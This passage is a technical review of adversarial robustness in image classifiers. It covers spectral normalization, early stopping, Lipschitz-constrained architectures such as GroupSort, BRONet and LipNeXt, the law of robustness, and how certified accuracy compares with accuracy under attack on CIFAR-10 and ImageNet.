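Test accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 9 points on average. Of all 32 adversarially trained combinations, 27 improved, five stayed the same and none got worse. Farnia and colleagues chose β using held-out images, and the options included no cap at all, which was the best choice in three of the ten ordinary training runs. They would usually have chosen no cap if capping hurt accuracy, so the evidence for normalization is the size of the gains rather than the absence of losses.

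The gains have more than one cause. With ℓ∞ attacks, the cap kept Inception and ResNet from fitting the training images as closely, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 50 to 6 points for Inception and from 54 to 19 for ResNet, as the theory predicts. With ℓ2 attacks, both networks still fitted all the training images, but their test accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points, probably because the cap led training to a different solution.

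In other runs, normalization made the training images easier to fit. On MNIST, the one-layer perceptron trained with the fast gradient method reached only 88% accuracy on both training and test images. With normalization, it reached 100% on training images and 96% on test images. Overfitting cannot have been the problem, since training and test accuracy were equal without normalization. Normalization seems to have helped the optimization.

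Apart from the perceptrons trained with the fast gradient method, MNIST networks gained two points at most. Those trained with PGD were already at 96% or 97%, so they had little room to improve. On SVHN, AlexNet gained three points with PGD and seven with the fast gradient method.

### Comparison with other regularizers

The main experiments used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, because the theory doesn't cover them. Farnia and colleagues compared these methods with spectral normalization in a separate test, using AlexNet with PGD training on CIFAR-10. The figures are the percentage of attacked images classified correctly.

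| Regularizer | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 |
| Batch normalization | 100 | 54 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 |
| Spectral normalization of the rearranged kernels | 100 | 55 |
| Spectral normalization of the true convolutions | 92 | 60 |

Spectral normalization did best, with an improvement of 12 points, but weight decay alone gave 7. The comparison also gave spectral normalization an advantage, because Farnia and colleagues chose its β from several values but report only one strength of weight decay and one dropout rate. Better-tuned weight decay might have closed part of the five-point gap. If the validation figures come from the 500 images used to choose β, each has a sampling error of about two points.

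The last two rows are the best evidence that the norms themselves matter. Both networks had the same nominal cap, but the kernel shortcut left the convolutions' true norms far above it. Limiting the true norms raised validation accuracy by five points. A lower cap on the kernels might have produced some of the same gain, since Farnia and colleagues chose the cap for the correct method and did not retune it for the shortcut.

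None of these runs combined spectral normalization with weight decay or batch normalization. Both are common in modern adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how much spectral normalization would add to a modern setup. Batch normalization might also cancel the cap on each layer's spectral norm, as it can in ordinary training.

The networks were also weak by current standards. The ResNet reached only 80% clean accuracy after ordinary training, while the plain seven-layer network that Roth and colleagues used reached 93.5%. A regularizer can help more when a network overfits badly.

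### How strong were the attacks?

Farnia and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget to 5% of the average ℓ2 norm of an input, which came to about 2.44 for CIFAR-10. At first sight, this looks very large compared with 128/255 (about 0.5), a common ℓ2 budget today for colour values from 0 to 1.

The two numbers are almost certainly on different scales. If 2.44 is 5% of the average length, that length is about 49. With values from 0 to 1, even an all-white image has a length of only $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, so typical photographs could not have an average length of 49. The inputs were probably standardized, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardizing each image separately gives a full image a length of 55 and a crop of 28 × 28 pixels a length of 48.5.

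If the colour values in a typical image have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25, a standardized budget of 2.44 corresponds to about 0.5 to 0.6 on the original scale. By this estimate, the attacks were close to today's usual size. The published 2.44 is not directly comparable with a budget of 0.5 on the original scale.

The experiments predate AutoAttack, so all their robust accuracies are upper estimates. A stronger attack might not reduce the advantage of normalization, though. Without normalization, the logits can keep growing during training, and very large logits can make the gradient too small for PGD to use. If this happened, the unnormalized networks were less robust than reported, and the benefit of normalization was larger. The results for the fast gradient method are less reliable, because a network can withstand that attack and still fail against PGD.

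### Early stopping

Early stopping, a simpler remedy for overfitting, became standard after these experiments. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout PGD training. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the learning rate first dropped, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising.

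They called this "robust overfitting" and found it on four datasets. The table shows the best robust test accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end, both in percent. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2, except on ImageNet, where they were 4/255 and 76/255.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, end | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
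| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

Early stopping means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that scored best. The best figures in the table are slightly optimistic because they come from the test images themselves. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 56.6% reported for TRADES on CIFAR-10. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

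Farnia and colleagues measured the gains from spectral normalization at the end of training, when the networks without it had fitted nearly all the attacked training images. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, normalization raised the accuracy of their three convolutional networks by 8 to 10 points. Early stopping might have achieved most of that improvement, since it gained 8.2 points in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. With ℓ2 attacks, normalization gained 5 to 12 points and early stopping only 2.7. But the two studies used different networks and training methods, and networks without weight decay may overfit more and so benefit more from early stopping.

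Results for other regularizers suggest that spectral normalization would add little to early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, two methods that alter the training images (cutout, which masks part of an image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images), and additional unlabelled images. None did better than early stopping alone, and combining them with early stopping typically brought no significant improvement, except in the case of the additional images. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent the overfitting.

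Their list of remedies doesn't include spectral normalization, which could behave differently. Early stopping can't help a network that never fits its training images, such as the perceptron on MNIST. It may also fail to replace spectral normalization in the ℓ2 runs where the normalized network fitted every training image and still did better on the test set. Wen and colleagues combined norm limits with PGD training, but they studied the gap between training and test error, which can shrink without any gain in robust accuracy. A more informative test would compare early-stopped networks with and without spectral normalization, using weight decay in both and attacking them with AutoAttack.

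### More data

Normalization has less overfitting to prevent when there are enough training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 20 million additional images generated by a diffusion model. Robust accuracy peaked around epoch 86 of 400 without these images but at the end of training with them, so stopping early no longer brought a significant benefit. Short training runs with the extra images underfitted.

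Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with AutoAttack. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With PGD training, its robust accuracy was 49.2% at its best point during training and 46.1% at the end. With a method that adds 500,000 images, the figures were 61.0% and 60.9%.

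A cap that works mainly by preventing memorization should therefore help less with this much data. It could hurt if it stops the network from fitting the extra images. Neither of these experiments tested a cap, so both claims are predictions.

### Network size and sensitivity

Huang and colleagues did not limit any norms, but they showed how a network's shape affects both its sensitivity and its robustness. If a layer connects $h_1$ units to $h_2$ units and its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, its expected spectral norm is at most

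$$\sigma\,(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}).$$

For 512 units on each side and σ = 0.02, the formula gives about 0.9. Doubling both widths at the same σ multiplies this by $\sqrt2$, which raises the product bound for ten such layers by a factor of 32. Trained weights are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) supports the same trend. In its theoretical analysis, the local Lipschitz constant grows as the square root of the width, and in its measurements, wider networks had larger local constants.

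Weight decay makes σ smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters so much in adversarial training because it lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant. If so, standard adversarial training already limits the norms mildly, which leaves less for spectral normalization to add. But their wide residual networks contain batch normalization, so the explanation is uncertain.

Their main experiment used a wide residual network whose blocks form three stages. They tried five depths for each stage and trained all 125 combinations with PGD. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million. The five most robust networks all had a shallow last stage, and the best one had about half as many weights as the standard design. Making the last stage narrower worked about as well as making it shallower.

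To find out why, they estimated a local Lipschitz constant around the test images, as Yang and colleagues had done. Narrowing the last stage lowered this constant and raised robust accuracy. Narrowing the second stage also lowered it but did not improve robust accuracy. Narrowing the first stage made its own blocks less sensitive, but not the whole network. Lower sensitivity was therefore not enough by itself to improve robust accuracy, and the early stages needed their full width to fit the attacked images.

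A better network shape gave a small but consistent benefit under AutoAttack. The table compares a standard network on CIFAR-10 with one of about the same size that has wider early stages and a narrower last stage. The figures are robust accuracy, in percent, at the best point of training.

| Training method | Standard shape | Narrower last stage |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| TRADES | 51.8 | 53.5 |
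| With 500,000 additional images | 61.0 | 61.6 |

These gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points remain after early stopping, so they are more relevant to current practice than the larger gains Farnia and colleagues measured at the end of training. But the smaller gains come from a change of architecture, and capping the norms may not have the same effect.

Huang and colleagues also found that a network can become too small. When they cut the width of every stage of the improved design to a quarter, the local Lipschitz constant was much lower, and attacks changed the network's predictions less often. But the smaller network made more mistakes even without an attack. Clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.6%, so accuracy under PGD also fell, from 55.0% to 50.9%.

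## Does a Lipschitz limit restrict what a network can learn?

Capping the layers' norms could harm adversarial training if it prevented the network from representing functions it needs to fit the adversarial images. In ReLU networks, such a cap does rule out some very simple functions. But a classifier's prediction depends only on which logit is largest, and scaling all the logits down doesn't change that, so the network can make the same predictions with a scaled-down version of a function that the cap rules out.

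### The absolute value function

The function $|x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units:

$$|x| = \phi(x)+\phi(-x) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\,\phi\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}x\right).$$

Both matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2, twice the network's true Lipschitz constant. Capping both norms at 1 divides each matrix by $\sqrt2$, and the network then computes $|x|/2$. With one hidden layer, no weights under this cap give a steeper multiple of $|x|$.

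Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved a general limit for the (∞,∞)-norm. They follow the network's output along a straight line through the input space and add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. The total is 2 for a function with constant slope 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for $|x|$. If the layers' norms multiply to $k$, the total can't exceed $2k$. This is because the input has a total of at most 2, a ReLU never raises the total, and the weighted sums in a layer multiply it by at most that layer's norm.

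Computing $|x|$ therefore requires $k \ge 2$ at any depth. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine corners has a total of 20 and requires $k \ge 10$, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. No finite $k$ is enough for a sine wave that continues forever.

This limit seems to matter in practice. Huster and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product of its layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty increased certified robustness at first, but then stopped helping and lowered clean accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so the problem was underfitting. Penalizing a tighter bound worked better. This bound treats the two layers together and gives the correct value of 1 for $|x|$. Along one line, the resulting network had a total above $2k$, which the product bound would have ruled out.

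Huster and colleagues also claim that their limit applies to the spectral norm. They assume that the spectral norm never exceeds the (∞,∞)-norm, but the column $(1,1)$ has a spectral norm of 1.41 and an (∞,∞)-norm of 1.

With spectral norms, depth does help. The first layer can place the input on a line in the plane. Each further layer can then rotate the plane and use one ReLU to bend the right half of the line slightly, while a large offset keeps the other unit switched on. Bending by an angle θ shortens the right half by the factor $\cos\theta$. Folding it onto the left half takes 180°, so 100 bends of 1.8° leave a slope of magnitude $\cos(1.8°)^{100}\approx0.95$ on the right and 1 on the left. Every layer has norm 1, but this network needs about a hundred layers to approximate a function with a single corner.

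### Why ReLU uses up the limit

A ReLU network can't compute $|x|$ exactly if each weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, however deep the network is. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved this in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* for every activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. They showed that if such a network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

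The proof works backwards from the output. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, none of which can lengthen a vector, so a gradient of length 1 means that none of them shortens it either. Let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights and $s_i$, between 0 and 1, the slopes of the units before it. Then

$$\sum_i s_i^2\,w_i^2 = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad \sum_i w_i^2 \le 1 ,$$

so every unit with a nonzero weight must have slope 1. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, for example, switching off the second unit would cut the length from 1 to 0.6. A ReLU with slope 1 everywhere does nothing, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer, and the same argument applies to the layer before.

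Most classifiers don't need a gradient of length 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10 to see whether the conflict still matters. The ReLU network's largest slope at the training images was only about 8. With tighter limits, more of its units stayed on. In the worst case, about 10% of them never switched off, so they acted as linear units.

### Sorting activations

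Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and turns a pair $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. The theorem about linear networks doesn't apply because each output depends on two units.

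With MaxMin, the absolute value needs only two layers of norm 1:

$$|x| = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\,\mathrm{MaxMin}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}x\right).$$

For $x=3$, the first layer gives $(2.12,-2.12)$, which is already in order, and the last layer returns $(2.12+2.12)/\sqrt2=3$. For $x=-3$, the first layer gives $(-2.12,2.12)$, sorting swaps the two values, and the last layer again returns 3. A ReLU would replace the −2.12 with zero and halve the output.

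Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof limits the (∞,∞)-norm of every layer after the first. It fails for the spectral norm because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm $\sqrt2$. They left the spectral case open but found no function that networks with limited spectral norms failed to approximate in practice. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies which piecewise linear functions GroupSort networks can represent. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar approximation result for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, including a version whose hidden layers are three units wider than the input.

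Spectral normalization also has the drawback that the smaller singular values still shrink the signal. Anil and colleagues compared it with a method that sets all the singular values to about one. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between their average outputs on real and generated images. The table shows the difference each network reached. A higher value means the network made better use of its Lipschitz limit.

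| Activation | Limit on the layers | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| ReLU | All singular values near one | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | Spectral normalization | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| MaxMin | All singular values near one | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Changing the activation and tightening the limit both helped. Spectral normalization also allows matrices whose singular values are all one, but training rarely reaches them without the stricter limit. The gain from the stricter limit must therefore come from better optimization.

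### The same decision boundaries

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a Lipschitz limit does not, in principle, restrict what a classifier can learn. Dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy or robustness, as with the earlier rescaling of the last layer.

For a plain ReLU network, the argument also covers caps on the individual layers. Dividing a layer's weights by a positive number, and adjusting the biases to match, only rescales the outputs of that layer and the later ones. Any such network therefore has a version with the same architecture, the same predictions and norms of at most 1 in every layer. For example, a network under this cap can't compute $|x|$, but it can still separate $|x|>1$ from $|x|<1$ by computing $|x|/2$ and using a threshold of 1/2.

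The ReLU network certifies only part of the distance to the decision boundary. At $x=3$, its output $|x|/2-1/2$ equals 1, so a Lipschitz bound of 1 certifies a distance of 1, although the boundary is 2 away. The MaxMin network computes $|x|-1=2$ and certifies the full distance.

Béthune and colleagues prove that this exact certificate is possible for two classes with any boundary. The function that achieves it is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz however complicated the boundary is. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this function for a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. Another 1-Lipschitz network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 training images with 99.9% accuracy.

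That result seems to conflict with Farnia and colleagues' finding that spectral normalization makes random labels much harder to learn. The scale of the loss is a likely reason. Béthune and colleagues multiplied the logits by 256 before computing the loss, which lets a capped network fit labels like one with a far larger Lipschitz constant. The two experiments also used different networks, so scale may not be the only reason.

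### Why the usual loss underfits

The number that multiplies the logits is the temperature τ. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a single output $f(x)$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y\,f(x)}\big),$$

and most software uses τ = 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by enlarging its logits. In fact, Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. In their digit classifier, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

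A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this. If an image lies 0.25 from the boundary, the output there is at most 0.25. At τ = 1, this gives the correct class a probability of 56% and a loss of 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.69 from guessing. Training therefore keeps pushing up the margins of images that are already correct. A misclassified image with output −0.25 has only $e^{0.25}\approx1.3$ times as much influence on the weights as the correct one, so training may leave a few difficult images misclassified to gain a little margin on many easy ones. At τ = 8, this ratio rises to $e^{2}\approx7.4$.

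As τ approaches zero, training reduces to maximizing the average of $y f(x)$, which can produce a very poor classifier. For example, two classes don't overlap if one has 20 points at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the other has 20 points at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The 1-Lipschitz function that maximizes the average rises by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second, but can fall by only 1 before the next rise. Its values therefore keep increasing overall, and no threshold classifies more than 52.5% of the points correctly.

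The table shows how temperature affected a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages, and the attacks are ℓ2 PGD.

| Temperature τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Attacked, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
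| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

The default τ is too low for the best accuracy under either attack. Increasing τ from 1 to 4 raises clean accuracy by 11 points and accuracy under attack by 4 to 9 points, but lowers certified accuracy at the larger budget by 16 points. The margin in a hinge loss, beyond which increasing an image's output no longer reduces the loss, controls the same trade-off. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

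Temperature and Lipschitz constant are interchangeable here, since multiplying a 1-Lipschitz function by τ makes it τ-Lipschitz. An eight-layer ReLU network with each layer's operator norm capped at β = 1.6 can compute the same functions as one with a cap of 1 and a temperature of $1.6^8\approx43$. When Farnia and colleagues chose β on held-out images, they were in effect also tuning the temperature.

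### Fitting noisy labels

A Lipschitz limit can still restrict a network that has to match labels of a fixed size, because rescaling its output, for example dividing it by ten, makes the fit worse. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that in this setting a smooth fit to noisy labels requires a very large number of parameters.

Take $n$ training inputs with $d$ numbers each and labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label for a given input. A model whose mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $a$ must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability, every such model with $p$ parameters satisfies

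$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant and logarithmic factors.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions. To fit random labels of ±1, a function must be far from its average at many of the points. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the chance of being that far from its average is roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$ at one point and $e^{-nd/L^2}$ at all $n$ points. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^{p}$ different functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the bound that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

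CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If $a/\sigma$ and all the omitted factors equal 1, a network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 12.4 with one million parameters, 3.9 with ten million, and 1 with 154 million.

These figures only illustrate how the bound scales. The theorem assumes inputs of length about 1, but a CIFAR-10 image has a length of roughly 30 when its values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the slope of 3.9 becomes 0.13, so moving the output from 1 to 0 takes an input change of about 7.7, far more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Taken literally, the bound doesn't rule out robustness on CIFAR-10.

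The 3,072 numbers that make up a real image are also far from independent. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and for handwritten digits they consider values from 15 to 150. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, $nd$ would be only 1.5 million, and a network with ten million parameters would face almost no restriction. In a comparison they call highly speculative, they estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

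The theorem requires noisy labels, because without noise a small model might fit all the labels smoothly. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct, but Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating its difficult images as the noise. The theorem also requires weights of bounded size. Its bound applies to the global Lipschitz constant, so a network could satisfy it by being steep only far from the images.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data without isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as classifiers. Its explicit constant weakens the simple estimate by a factor of at least 512. The result also requires $na^2 \ge 4{,}096\,\ln(16/\delta)$, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 50,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, $a$ must be at least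 0.69. The noise level must also be at least 0.69, which for labels of ±1 means that at least about 22% of them are flipped at random. The proven bound is therefore of little use for the real CIFAR-10.

### Which limits affect adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a network that predicts the right class for every perturbation of an image within the budget. Capping the layers' norms in a plain ReLU network doesn't rule out any predictions the network could otherwise make, so it can't lower the architecture's best possible robust accuracy. Norm-limited ReLU networks have weak certificates, but this doesn't affect adversarial training, which doesn't use certificates.

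A cap affects training much more through the scale of the loss than by restricting the decision boundaries a network can represent. In the experiments of Farnia and colleagues, a cap lowered AlexNet's accuracy on attacked training images. Unless some other part of the network depends on scale, the cap didn't remove any decision boundaries, so accuracy must have dropped because the cap changed the loss and the optimization. Multiplying the logits by a constant while keeping the cap would test this. If accuracy on those images recovered, the scale of the logits was the cause. With batch normalization, the network can restore the scale of its signals between layers, so a cap on the convolutions should cause less underfitting.

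The law of Bubeck and Sellke applies when a network fits noise or very difficult labels. A cap that prevents this may lower training accuracy without harming accuracy on new images, and AlexNet's accuracy on attacked test images did rise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can also avoid the law by stopping once its training error reaches the noise level, and cite the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as support. More data also makes the noise difficult to memorize, even without a cap. With 20 million additional images, $n$ grows about 400-fold, so the Lipschitz constant needed to fit the noise grows 20-fold at the same network size.

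## How do strictly Lipschitz networks compare with adversarially trained ones?

A network can be designed so that its Lipschitz constant stays small throughout training. We can then use its margins to prove that many of its predictions are safe from attack. Adversarial training alone doesn't provide such proofs, but adversarially trained networks are more accurate under attack, especially ℓ∞ attacks.

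### Building an orthogonal layer

A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, but the network learns poorly if the layers also shrink the signal. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are one, so they preserve the length of every vector. An ordinary gradient step changes these singular values, so most methods keep the layer orthogonal by training an unrestricted matrix $V$ and computing an orthogonal matrix $W$ from it.

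Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

$$W = I - 2P,\qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top ,$$

where $V$ has more rows than columns and its columns are linearly independent. The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and removes the rest. Subtracting that part twice flips its sign, as a mirror would, and leaves the vector's length unchanged. In algebra, $P$ is symmetric and $PP=P$, so $W^\top W = I-4P+4P = I$.

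For example, let $V$ be the column $(1,2)$. Then $V^\top V=5$ and

$$W = I-\frac25\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps $(3,4)$ to $(-1.4,-4.8)$, and both vectors have length 5. $W$ remains orthogonal if training changes $V$ to any other nonzero column.

If $V$ were square and invertible, $P$ would be the identity and $W$ would be $-I$ whatever the entries of $V$, so the layer could learn nothing. Lai and colleagues typically give $V$ a quarter or half as many columns as rows. A single such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it can't rotate the plane by 30°, although two successive reflections can.

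For a convolution, they apply the same formula to each wave pattern in the image:

1. Pad the image and the kernel with zeros, and take the Fourier transform of both.
2. For each wave, take the matrix $V$ that the transformed kernel provides and compute $W$ from it.
3. Multiply the image's channel values for that wave by $W$.
4. Transform the result back and cut off the padding.

The Fourier transform scales the norm of every vector by the same factor, and the inverse transform undoes this scaling, so the convolution is orthogonal until the last step. That step removes the padding, which can reduce the output's norm but not increase it.

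Some older methods approximate $W$ iteratively, using a truncated power series or Newton's method. If the approximation stops too early, the layer may stretch some vectors slightly, which would invalidate the robustness proof. Lai and colleagues found that a layer based on Newton's method lost its orthogonality under a common choice of starting weights. Their own formula needs no such approximation, but it requires a small matrix inverse for every wave.

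### Training without a second matrix

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops $V$ and updates the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by $\exp(A)$, where $A$ is a small matrix with $A^\top=-A$. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so the product remains orthogonal.

Computing the exponential exactly would take too long, but $A$ is tiny at the low learning rates that large networks need, so Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential as $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ for the smallest updates. If an update rotates a plane by 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches vectors by a factor of 1.0000001. These errors could still add up over thousands of updates, so Hu and colleagues reset all the singular values to one after each pass through the data.

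Their network also has no ordinary convolutions. A filter whose only nonzero entries are two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, stretches a constant image by $|a+b|$ and an image of alternating stripes by $|a-b|$. These factors can't both equal one unless $a$ or $b$ is zero. Hu and colleagues prove in general that a convolution with one channel and wrap-around padding preserves every length only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

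LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. With suitable rotations, it can reproduce MaxMin.

### A certificate from one forward pass

For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the earlier certificate gives a safe ℓ2 distance equal to the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. A user can compute it from the logits after one ordinary forward pass. A margin of 0.2 certifies a distance of 0.141, or 36/255, the smallest of the three distances that papers on these networks usually report. The largest, 108/255, needs a margin of 0.6.

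Randomized smoothing, another way to certify a classifier, averages predictions over many noisy copies of each image. It takes much more computation per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

In BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from their layers, the first layer isn't strictly orthogonal. Training only regularizes its norm, and the ImageNet version has several more such layers. The certificate has to include these layers' norms, but they depend only on the weights, so a user can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

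Since the margins determine the certificate, the loss has to enlarge them, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues therefore multiply the usual loss by $(1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its logit. This factor is about 0.03 at $p=0.5$ and 0.00001 at $p=0.9$, so images whose margins are already large add little to the loss. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the new loss raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

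### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, because some images without a certificate may still be safe, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Lai and colleagues measured both on a medium-sized BRONet at the same ℓ2 budgets, using AutoAttack for the attacks. The network's clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives its certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in percent.

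| ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, certified | CIFAR-100, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, certified | Tiny-ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 12.3 | 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified 40.4% and the 62.6% measured under AutoAttack. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the steepest allowed rate all the way to the attacked image, but real margins evidently shrink more slowly. Interpolating between the certified figures gives a certified accuracy of 62.6% at a budget of about 54/255, so AutoAttack needed changes roughly twice as large as the certificate guarantees to bring this network down to that accuracy.

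A better attack can lower a network's accuracy under attack but not its certified accuracy. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists one CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the testers also tried adversarial images made for a related network.

### Current results

The table shows the strongest recent certified results from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, beside leading RobustBench results for adversarially trained networks. The ℓ∞ entry topped the leaderboard in April 2026. The ℓ2 entry comes from a 2020 RobustBench list and is probably out of date. Accuracies are percentages.

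| Network | Dataset | Measure | Norm and budget | Clean | Robust | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | Generated |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Certified | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | Generated |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | Certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 4 million generated |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 | None |
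| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | None |
| BRONet | ImageNet | Certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 2 million generated |
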